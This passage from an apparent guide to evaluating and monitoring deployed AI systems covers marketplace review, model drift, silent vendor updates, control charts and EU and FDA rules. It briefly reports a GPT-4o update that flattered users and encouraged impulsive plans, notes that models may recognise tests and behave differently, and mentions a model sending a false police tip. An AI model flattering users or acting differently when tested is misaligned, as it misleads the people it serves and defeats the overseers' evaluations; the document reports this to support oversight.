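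A human reviewer can judge whether the instruction fits the product's purpose, but has limited time and usually sees only a few screens or conversations. Stores therefore tend to reserve human review for products that a scan has flagged or that request sensitive access.

In a hypothetical example of these checks working together, a store receives 10,000 add-ons, of which 100 are harmful. Its scan flags 90 of the harmful ones and 3% of the others, which is 297. Reviewers look at all 387 and reject 80% of the flagged harmful ones, or 72. The other 28 harmful add-ons go on sale. They make up only about 0.3% of the listings, but that share matters less than how many people install them, because one harmful add-on with a million users could do more damage than 27 that nobody downloads.

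Rejected developers can also try again. If each attempt had a 28% chance of success, someone who submitted three different versions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one listed. As with the face checks, a store has to count attempts per developer. A clear explanation of why it rejected a product may also help an attacker as much as an honest developer.

A store can find out what its review misses by submitting harmless test products with planted faults, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many get through. This covers only the kinds of fault that the testers thought of. The store can also choose listed products at random and examine them much more closely than in the first review. If 0.3% of listed products were faulty, it would need to examine about 1,000 to have a good chance of finding any, and would expect to find about three. Buyers would learn more from either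 result than from a "reviewed" badge.

### When a product changes after listing

A store that lists a downloadable program can keep a copy of what it reviewed and check that customers receive the same file. With many AI products, however, the customer installs a small program that sends each request to the developer's servers, which hold the model, its instructions and its filters. The developer can change any of these the day after approval without sending the store a new file.

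Most such changes are innocent. A developer might switch to a cheaper model or replace one that its supplier has withdrawn. But the new combination could give worse medical advice or reveal private information that the old one protected. A dishonest developer could submit a harmless product and add the harmful instructions later, or show the harmless version only to accounts that seem to belong to reviewers.

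A platform operator can require developers to report changes to a product's model or instructions. It can also ask each product the same questions at irregular intervals, from accounts that look ordinary, and compare the answers over time. Artificial Analysis used a similar comparison to find degraded hosting services. Small changes would be hard to detect this way, because answers vary even when the product hasn't changed.

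Limits that the platform enforces itself are more dependable. If an invoice add-on has no permission to send email, a new instruction to email copies of invoices to the developer will fail even if nobody notices the change. The platform can also ask for the customer's approval again when a product requests new access. These limits don't help with a product that needs broad access to do its job, or with one that gives bad advice.

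### What only the platform can see

A platform operator can spot rare faults that individual shops would miss, because it receives complaints about the same product from many shops. Suppose a customer service chatbot invents a refund policy in one of every 2,000 conversations. A shop with 500 conversations a month would have about one case every four months, and might take it for a misunderstanding. If 1,000 similar shops use the chatbot, there would be about 250 cases a month. If 2% of the people affected complain to the platform, it would receive about five complaints a month about the same fault from different shops.

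The timing of a problem also helps identify its cause. If refunds and cancellations rise at hundreds of shops on the same day, the developer has probably changed something, whereas a rise at one shop more likely has a local cause. Depending on what data it has, the platform may also see a product contact a new server, use a permission for the first time, or lose customers much faster than its rivals.

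A popular product will attract more complaints than an obscure one, so the platform should compare complaints per thousand uses. Competitors can organise false complaints. Some people harmed by an AI product, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring tool, are not the platform's customers and may not know which product was involved or where to report it. Platforms also have good reason not to read private conversations, but they can often detect a problem from counts of errors, refunds and permissions.

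An operator may hesitate to act on problems it finds, because it often takes a share of each sale and loses money by removing a popular product. Buyers can ask what level of complaints triggers a review and how quickly the operator tells existing customers about a fault. They can also ask whether it publishes the dates of changes to a product's model, so that they know when to repeat their own tests.

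## Why is a single assessment not enough?

A test result describes how one version of a system performed on one set of cases at one time. Even if the test was sound, the result can stop being accurate later. The inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them may change over time and alter the system's performance, which is called drift. The vendor may also change the product, or its users may start to use it differently.

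### The people or the inputs change

In 2023 Google's program for reading mammograms ran at two London screening services without affecting anyone's care (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The researchers had set the program's threshold on data from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

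The program ranked the old and new images equally well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both, but too many of the new scores fell above the threshold. After the researchers reset the threshold, the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. New equipment may have been one reason for the shift. In the older images, the program recalled 10.9% of women photographed with one manufacturer's newer scanner and 6.3% of those photographed with the same manufacturer's older one.

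Inputs can also change suddenly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model that raised 43% more alerts in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, when patients' characteristics and symptoms changed sharply. Its users temporarily switched it off.

What a system detects may become rarer even if each case looks the same as before. Suppose a system has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity and checks 10,000 cases a month, and the base rate falls from 5% to 1%.

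| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 100 |
| – flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Non-cases | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| – flagged | 475 | 495 |
| PPV | 475 of 950, or 50% | 95 of 590, or 16% |

Half of the alerts used to be false, and now about five in six are. The system has not changed, and a new test of its sensitivity and specificity would give the same results as the old one.

### The relation between inputs and outcomes changes

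A model might learn from old records that patients with a certain illness have a 10% risk of dying. If a better treatment later halves that risk, the model will keep predicting 10% because new patients look just like the earlier ones.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined an intensive care registry covering 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations between patients' characteristics and death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. Yet a model built on the earlier patients ranked the later ones by risk about as well, probably because the changes partly cancelled out. Only the overall level of predicted risk was wrong. The paper calls this "level drift", which a hospital can correct by adjusting the baseline risk. In "structural drift", the model gives individual factors the wrong weights, and someone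 has to re-estimate them.

Drift in the level of a model's predictions is easy to miss. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tracked a model that predicts severe tooth loss, built on 2016 survey data and then left unchanged. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but just 79 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted, down from 101 in 2016. A health service that used the model to plan treatment would have prepared for about a quarter more cases than occurred.

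### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis and colleagues followed three models for much longer than most studies do. The models predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The researchers trained them on 2013 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on almost 1.6 million operations.

All three models became less accurate and less well calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks matched actual rates less closely. The readmission model changed the most. Actual readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Even if the model had kept its initial sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 68%, that fall alone would have cut its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are actually readmitted, from about 18% to 14.5%.

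The researchers also ran a second copy of each model and recalibrated it whenever an automatic check found that its calibration had worsened.

| Model | AUROC in 2013 | Recalibrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.88 | 2014, 2018 | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored |
| Readmission | 0.76 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | Calibration and accuracy restored |
| Pneumonia | 0.85 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored |

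Every model needed correcting in the first year after its training data ended. Eight of the 12 recalibrations were in 2014 and 2020, and none after 2020, so the models did not need recalibrating at regular intervals.

As a side effect, the corrections lowered the readmission model's sensitivity below its starting level. The gap in accuracy between men and women had widened in all three original models. Recalibration returned the gap nearly to its starting size for readmission and narrowed it somewhat for death, but made no difference for pneumonia. A hospital therefore has to test separate groups both before and after a correction. These were research models, and 91% of the patients were men, so a commercial product in another hospital could drift faster or more slowly.

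### The vendor changes the model or its instructions

The best-known study of vendor updates, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. In a test of whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped working through the problem step by step, although it was instructed to.

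The first version of the study used only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite", so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a large loss of ability. The June version did better on numbers that were not prime. The paper also objected that the study's programming test penalised GPT-4 for adding explanations around its code and never checked whether the code was correct.

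The figures above come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite. This only partly answers the first objection, because about two-thirds of composite numbers in the range used are divisible by 2 or 5, which is easy to see from the last digit. The critics had left such numbers out of their own test. The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed but weak evidence that its abilities declined, though a customer whose instructions stopped working would have had a problem either way.

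Updates to predictive systems can also help some cases and harm others. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial program, on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave its highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642. But 11 cancers lost the top score. The new version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. A clinic that sends every top-scoring image to an extra reader would need to know these results before installing the update.

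A vendor can change a product without changing the model. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed its programming tool, Claude Code, to write shorter messages. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction four days after releasing it. In March it had also lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, a change it reversed a month later.

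In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve language models to customers' software. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. That is about one per endpoint every 14 months, though the rate varied by provider from none to more than two a year.

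Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected models whose parameters anyone can download, which customers might have expected to stay the same. The method does not show whether a change made answers better or worse, or whether the company altered the model or only the software that runs it. Two of the four companies the researchers contacted did not reply, and the other two declined to give details.

Customers often cannot check which model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the developer's safety report. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases in 19 months. The company listed them in its release notes, but a buyer who recorded only the name in a test report could not later tell which release had been tested.

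### Users find new uses and adapt to the system

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had done well in most tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for such flattery. It did not announce the update prominently, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

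Part of the problem was that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than OpenAI had seen a year earlier. Flattery that does little harm to someone who wants a recipe could do a great deal to someone in a crisis.

A new use can also lower average performance. Suppose the invented city's chatbot still gets 7% of ordinary benefits questions wrong, but residents start asking it to draft appeals against refused claims, and it gets 30% of those wrong. Once appeals make up a fifth of its work, its overall error rate is 11.6%, above the city's limit of 10%. The city could not have predicted this from its original test, which contained no appeals.

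People may also change their behaviour because of the system. Some Australian children got past age checks by repeating them, as the last section described. Students who know that a university uses an essay detector can reword a chatbot's text until it passes, which lowers the detector's sensitivity. If the detector instead deters cheating, the base rate falls and a larger share of its accusations will be false.

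Users can also influence how an AI system behaves. OpenAI used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the GPT-4o update, and believes this weakened the training that had limited flattery, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. There is little good evidence on how common such effects are, and NIST lists research on feedback between people and AI systems as insufficient.

### What tests before release cannot reproduce

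Some failures appear only in use, even if the vendor, the users and the cases all stay the same. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) explains why. It draws on 87 papers and three practitioner workshops, so it presents expert reasoning more than new measurements.

One reason is that outputs vary from run to run. A dangerous reply that a chatbot gives once in 10,000 questions would probably not turn up in the city's 384 test cases, but residents would receive about four such replies a year.

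Real users interrupt, change the subject and act on replies they have misunderstood, in more combinations than a tester could script. Rao and colleagues note that a model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

The third reason is that a deployed model depends on servers, filters, tools and other software that a test may not include. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in this software in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic. If a user's first request went to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so one tester could have seen repeated poor answers while another saw none. Another fault could make the same prompt work on one request and fail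 on the next. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting.

### When one test may be enough

Repeated testing costs money, and a fixed system in a stable setting may need little of it. Several results above support this. The tooth-loss model lost almost none of its ability to rank people in eight years, and the intensive care model also kept its ranking ability. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints for an average of about four months each and found no changes in any of them.

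How long an assessment stays valid depends largely on how the buyer uses the output. A clinic that calls the 100 highest-risk patients each month only needs the model to rank patients correctly, and the ranking tends to stay accurate. A hospital that acts whenever a predicted risk passes 10% also needs the percentages themselves to be accurate, and in these studies their accuracy changed more than the ranking's.

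A small study seems to show that calibration can fail even in a stable setting. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested an unchanged model on 152 later patients. Neither the inputs nor the rate of severe thirst differed significantly from those in the development data, but the model's predictions were too high on average and too extreme. However, 152 patients are too few to rule out a change in the setting. The model may also have been badly calibrated from the start, since overly extreme predictions are a common sign that a model fitted its development data too closely.

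A single test is therefore easiest to justify when the buyer controls the version, the inputs and base rate have been shown to be steady, people use the system for one fixed purpose, and errors do little harm or are quickly noticed. A program that reads printed serial numbers from the same camera on a factory line could meet all these conditions, but a chatbot on a vendor's server meets few of them. Some hosting companies make it easier to control the version. Abraham and Bucknall found that one of them, Replicate, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can confirm that they are still using the version they tested.

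### How long to wait between tests

How often to test is still an open question, according to Rao and colleagues, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the error rate rises steadily after each test, and each test leads to a correction that brings it back down. Longer intervals save on testing but allow more errors to build up. The total cost is lowest when the interval in months is:

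T = √(2K / (N × r × c))

Here K is the cost of a test, N is the number of cases a month, r is the monthly rise in the error rate, and c is the cost of each extra error. The city's chatbot handles about 3,300 questions a month. If a test costs $8,000, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month and a wrong reply costs $50, the city should test about every ten months. If a wrong reply costs $500, it should test about every three months. If a wrong reply costs $50 but the error rate rises four times as fast, it should test about every five months.

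The city won't know the rate of change when it starts, so it should begin with short intervals between tests and lengthen them if little changes. The early recalibrations in the surgery study are another reason to run the first re-test within months. The formula is a poor guide where a single error could kill someone, because delaying a re-test to save money would be hard to defend.

A vendor's update can alter an AI system's performance overnight, so customers can't assume that change will be gradual. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers test each update before adopting it, with automatic checks that block any version that falls below set standards. This works only if the vendor announces the update and lets customers stay on the old version while they test. A customer without those rights needs tests at regular intervals as well, and should re-test whenever it changes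 its own equipment, users or purpose.

Besides costing more, frequent testing produces more false alarms, as checking many groups does. Monthly tests of an unchanged chatbot at the usual 5% significance level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. An unnecessary correction could then make the chatbot worse for some residents.

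## How is a deployed system monitored, and what does monitoring miss?

Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly after it goes into use. If the invented city re-tested its benefits chatbot only every ten months, it could miss a change for nearly that long. Monitoring adds smaller, regular checks between those tests, and someone must have the power to act on the results.

### A monitoring scheme for the city's chatbot

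The city keeps a private set of 300 questions with agreed answers and reruns it after every update. It also reruns it monthly, because vendors do not announce every change. The city can then compare two versions question by question. Suppose the new version gets 15 questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects only 5 of the old one's mistakes. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the city should ask the vendor what changed.

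A fixed set of test questions cannot show how the chatbot handles questions that residents have only just started to ask, so each month staff also check a random sample of 400 of the roughly 3,300 live replies. If live errors rise while the fixed set's score holds steady, residents' questions have probably changed, but if both results get worse, the chatbot itself has probably changed. Staff should also re-mark a few old replies each month to check whether the markers have become stricter or more lenient.

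Some warning signs are available the same day because checking them doesn't require anyone to work out the right answer first. The city can count how many questions arrive in Spanish and how often the chatbot passes a resident to a caseworker. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends similar signals for hospitals, such as missing data, the number of alerts and how often staff override them. A jump in one of these counts does not prove that the replies are worse, since Spanish questions might double after a leaflet campaign. Complaints are better evidence of harm, but many residents who get a wrong answer never find out.

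Before launch, the city writes down which results will lead to an investigation and which to a suspension. An unusual monthly error rate might lead to a review within a week, while a single reply that causes a family to lose its food assistance might lead the city to stop the system from answering questions on that topic immediately. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules" of this kind, with someone clearly responsible for them, because a hospital may otherwise keep using a model that has got worse without anyone noticing.

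Someone also needs the authority to apply the rules. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk in which Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The article separates three decisions: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to restart. In the city, any supervisor might close a topic, but only the head of the benefits service could restart it. The city also needs a rehearsed plan for caseworkers to take over the chatbot's questions, or the person in charge will hesitate to suspend it. Slow detection is also a problem. It took two months for anyone to detect and report a false tip that one of Anthropic's models had sent to a police website.

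### When should an alarm sound?

Suppose the vendor has fixed some early faults and the chatbot now normally gets 4% of replies wrong. A sample of 400 will contain 16 errors on average, but chance will produce more in some months and fewer in others. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, compares each result with a limit that chance would rarely exceed. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate *p*, where *n* is the number of cases checked:

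limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the city, the threshold is 0.04 + 3 × 0.0098, or about 6.9%, so the alarm sounds at 28 errors. If nothing has changed, the alarm will still sound about once in 25 years.

If the true error rate rises to 6%, the average monthly sample will contain 24 errors, fewer than the 28 needed to trigger the alarm. Only about 23% of samples will reach 28, so there is a 21% chance that six months will pass without an alarm. By then, about 400 more residents than usual will have received a wrong reply.

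If the city increased its checks to 1,600 cases a month, the limit would fall to about 5.5%, and a rise to 6% would set off the alarm in 81% of months. But if staff need 15 minutes to work out the right answer and mark each reply, the monthly workload would grow from 100 hours to 400.

A cumulative chart makes better use of the original 400 cases because it carries over results from earlier months. Each month, the city takes the number of errors, subtracts 20 (halfway between the 16 it expects and the 24 it wants to catch) and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 10. Suppose three consecutive months bring 24, 23 and 25 errors. None would trigger the monthly chart, but the running total goes from 4 to 7 to 12, and the alarm sounds in the third month.

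| | Average wait after a rise to 6% | Average wait after a rise to 5% | False alarms | Staff time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly chart, 400 cases | 4.4 months | 21 months | About one in 25 years | 100 hours |
| Monthly chart, 1,600 cases | 1.2 months | 5 months | About one in 40 years | 400 hours |
| Cumulative chart, 400 cases | 3.2 months | 11 months | About one in 30 years | 100 hours |

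The city can accept more than one false alarm in 25 years, since each one leads only to an investigation. With a limit of two standard deviations, the monthly chart would raise an alarm at 24 errors. It would catch a rise to 6% in just over half of all months and give a false alarm about every two and a half years. All these figures depend on the city knowing the normal error rate. A single month's sample measures that rate only to within about two percentage points, so the city should pool several months before setting a limit.

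A chart of the overall error rate will not protect small groups. If 5% of questions are in Spanish and their error rate jumps from 4% to 24%, the overall rate rises only from 4% to 5%, and the monthly chart would take almost two years on average to signal the change. The city should keep testing Spanish questions separately. A monthly sample of 400 will usually miss very rare errors, so the city has to rely on complaints and on searches for kinds of failure it already knows about.

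### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

The charts cover only whether replies are right. Rao and colleagues' report for NIST draws on workshops and published papers and divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table are for the invented city.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Error rate in sampled replies |
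| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system | Residents who ask the same question again |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to obtain another resident's details |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and policies | Whether the vendor deletes personal data on time |
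| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether fewer eligible families apply for help |

Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the published papers. The researchers suggest this may mean the subject is underexplored. Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention in both.

The report describes five kinds of barrier common to all six categories. Few trusted standards exist for monitoring. Organisations can see little of what happens inside other companies' products, and companies share little information about incidents. Products change quickly, competition discourages oversight, and monitoring needs money and skilled staff. Employers also cannot see some use, because staff may use AI services on their personal accounts even when they have an approved tool.

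Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to find. A city that automatically records response times might chart them carefully while nobody checks whether applications for food assistance are falling. Participants wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review. The report lists problems but gives no method for setting these thresholds, so a buyer will have to look elsewhere for techniques such as control charts.

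### When the outcome arrives late or never

Calculating an error rate requires knowing the right answers. Once a system is in use, these are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to a paper that Rao and colleagues quote. If a hospital uses a model to predict whether patients will die within a year, it cannot fully score a prediction until that year is over. If the model goes wrong in January, the first complete results will arrive the following January, after a year of faulty predictions. In the city, a resident whom the chatbot wrongly describes as ineligible may never apply, so no official record will show that the family qualified.

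Hospitals can partly compensate for the delay in learning patient outcomes by monitoring the model's inputs and the distribution of its scores, which are available immediately. This will reveal a new scanner or an influx of older patients, but not a better treatment that changes only the outcomes.

Automation can also remove a check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses AI that would report normal X-rays in the UK without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find mistakes through discrepancy audits of radiologists' reports, which aren't possible when no radiologist was involved. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal. It argues that incident reports are not enough, because people report few problems with medical devices.

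Even random checks can miss a lot. If the AI wrongly clears two X-rays in every 1,000 and radiologists re-read 500 a month, they will find one error a month on average. In any given month, they have a 37% chance of finding none. At that rate, they would need many months to notice that the errors had doubled.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom will deteriorate unless someone acts. It misses another 10 who will also deteriorate. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating.

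| | If nobody had acted | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who did not | 60 | 80 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorated | 10 | 10 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 50, or 80% | 20 of 30, or 67% |

When staff respond to an alert and prevent an emergency, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, so the model appears worse as staff respond better. A hospital that relied on these records might switch off a model that had helped to prevent 20 emergencies. If the vendor retrains it on the same records, the model may rate such patients as low-risk and stop flagging them.

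Withholding a random share of the alerts would reveal the model's true accuracy, but it could also leave patients without help they need. Comparing treated patients with flagged patients whom nobody treated is safer but misleading, because staff tend to treat the sickest first. A hospital can at least measure positive predictive value (PPV) in a silent trial before launch, then record what staff did after each alert, so that it can compare a later fall in PPV with a rise in treatment. Rao and colleagues report that one workshop participant asked how a closer link between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift, but they record no answer.

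### Records split among companies

When the chatbot gives a wrong reply, the city has the resident's complaint, the vendor has the chatbot's instructions and the documents it looked up, and the model's developer knows which version of the model answered. Someone has to match these records to find the cause, but the companies may be unwilling or unable to share them. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully pass on without consent, and promises of confidentiality to other customers can also restrict sharing.

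The city can ask all the companies to store the same reference number with each reply, so that records can be matched without sending every conversation to every company. The companies also need to keep the records long enough to investigate problems discovered later. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the resident learns of a refused claim after 60, it will be too late to find out what went wrong.

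### How many hospitals monitor?

The best figures on monitoring come from US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses an American Hospital Association survey conducted between April and September 2024. Of the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, including 58% that had done so for most or all of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said no.

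These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor. One person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and a hospital that checked only once after launch would count as a yes. Only 51% of hospitals responded. The researchers adjusted for differences in size and type, but hospitals more interested in the subject may still have been more likely to reply.

Interviews suggest that some checks are basic. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that most institutions it covered used ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical centre said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the team had started with an annual check. A physician at another large health system described comparing a tool's performance with its published figures "at some time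 point down the road".

The survey also predates the spread of generative AI in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations. Hospitals can eventually compare a sepsis model's predictions with diagnoses, but to check a note, someone has to listen to the recording or remember the visit.

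### What the vendor and the buyer should each do

Only the vendor can watch its servers and compare all its customers, so it should look for faults there and announce its changes. The buyer knows its own cases and should check a sample of them, report errors to the vendor and keep the power to stop using the system. Regulators can collect reports from many buyers and, where the law allows, force a vendor to fix a fault. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that procurement terms explicitly divide the monitoring work, since each side may otherwise assume the other is doing it.

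The Australian guide *Questions to ask AI suppliers* advises buyers to ask whether they can test changes before the supplier applies them. It also lists points to get in writing, including how and when updates will happen, how quickly the supplier must report incidents, and who can shut the system down. The city would have to add the right to stay on a fixed version, which the guide does not cover. Its contract might contain terms like these.

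| Subject | Possible term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 30 days' notice of changes to the model, instructions, filters or data sources | Gives staff time to rerun the private test set |
| Fixed version | The right to keep the tested version for 90 days after an update | Lets the city refuse a worse version while the vendor repairs it |
| Incidents | A report within three days of any serious fault, including one found at another customer | Warns the city about faults its own sample would miss |
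| Records | Logs kept for a year, with shared reference numbers | Allows the city to investigate late complaints |
| Exit | Export of all conversations and settings in a usable format, then deletion | Makes it practical to leave |

A fixed version may lack a security repair, so the contract should allow urgent repairs at short notice, with a re-test afterwards. The vendor also cannot promise to keep a model that its own supplier is about to withdraw, so the city should ask how much notice the supplier gives and require the vendor to pass on any such notice immediately.

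A city's right to leave the contract is of little use if it can no longer answer residents' questions without the chatbot. If it has dismissed most of its caseworkers, it may have to keep paying for a service it knows is getting worse. The guide suggests asking suppliers whether the buyer could continue to operate without the AI, and the city should ask itself the same question each year.

### Legal duties in the European Union

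The EU's AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them according to the vendor's instructions and tell the vendor about risks they find.

Most buyers do not yet benefit from these duties. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the July 2026 law postponed all obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. However, Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, lists the monitoring and incident duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 for many products already covered by EU safety law. A hospital buying an AI medical device should therefore ask which date the vendor is working to and, whatever the answer, put the monitoring the hospital needs in the contract.

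Vendors will also have more freedom in how they monitor. According to FPF (2026), lawmakers removed the requirement for a standard EU monitoring plan in July 2026, and the Commission must publish guidance instead. A flexible plan can suit the product better, but buyers will find it harder to compare vendors. The Act's exemption for systems already on sale also applies to monitoring, and a system qualifies if just one unit was on the market by the deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

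### The FDA's work on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI medical devices but has no central way to track how they perform in hospitals, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). The agency issued draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their lives. Its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing that guidance and drafting advice on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

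Regulation of generative AI devices is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It drew more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that their advice varied widely.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI medical devices. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, reports that a group of hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent evaluation reports. Pooling this data could reveal faults that no single hospital would notice, just as pooled complaints can for a platform operator. Since August, hospitals have also been able to report individual AI errors through ECRI's problem reporting network. The FDA project will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and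 still has a year of data to collect, so full results are unlikely before 2028.
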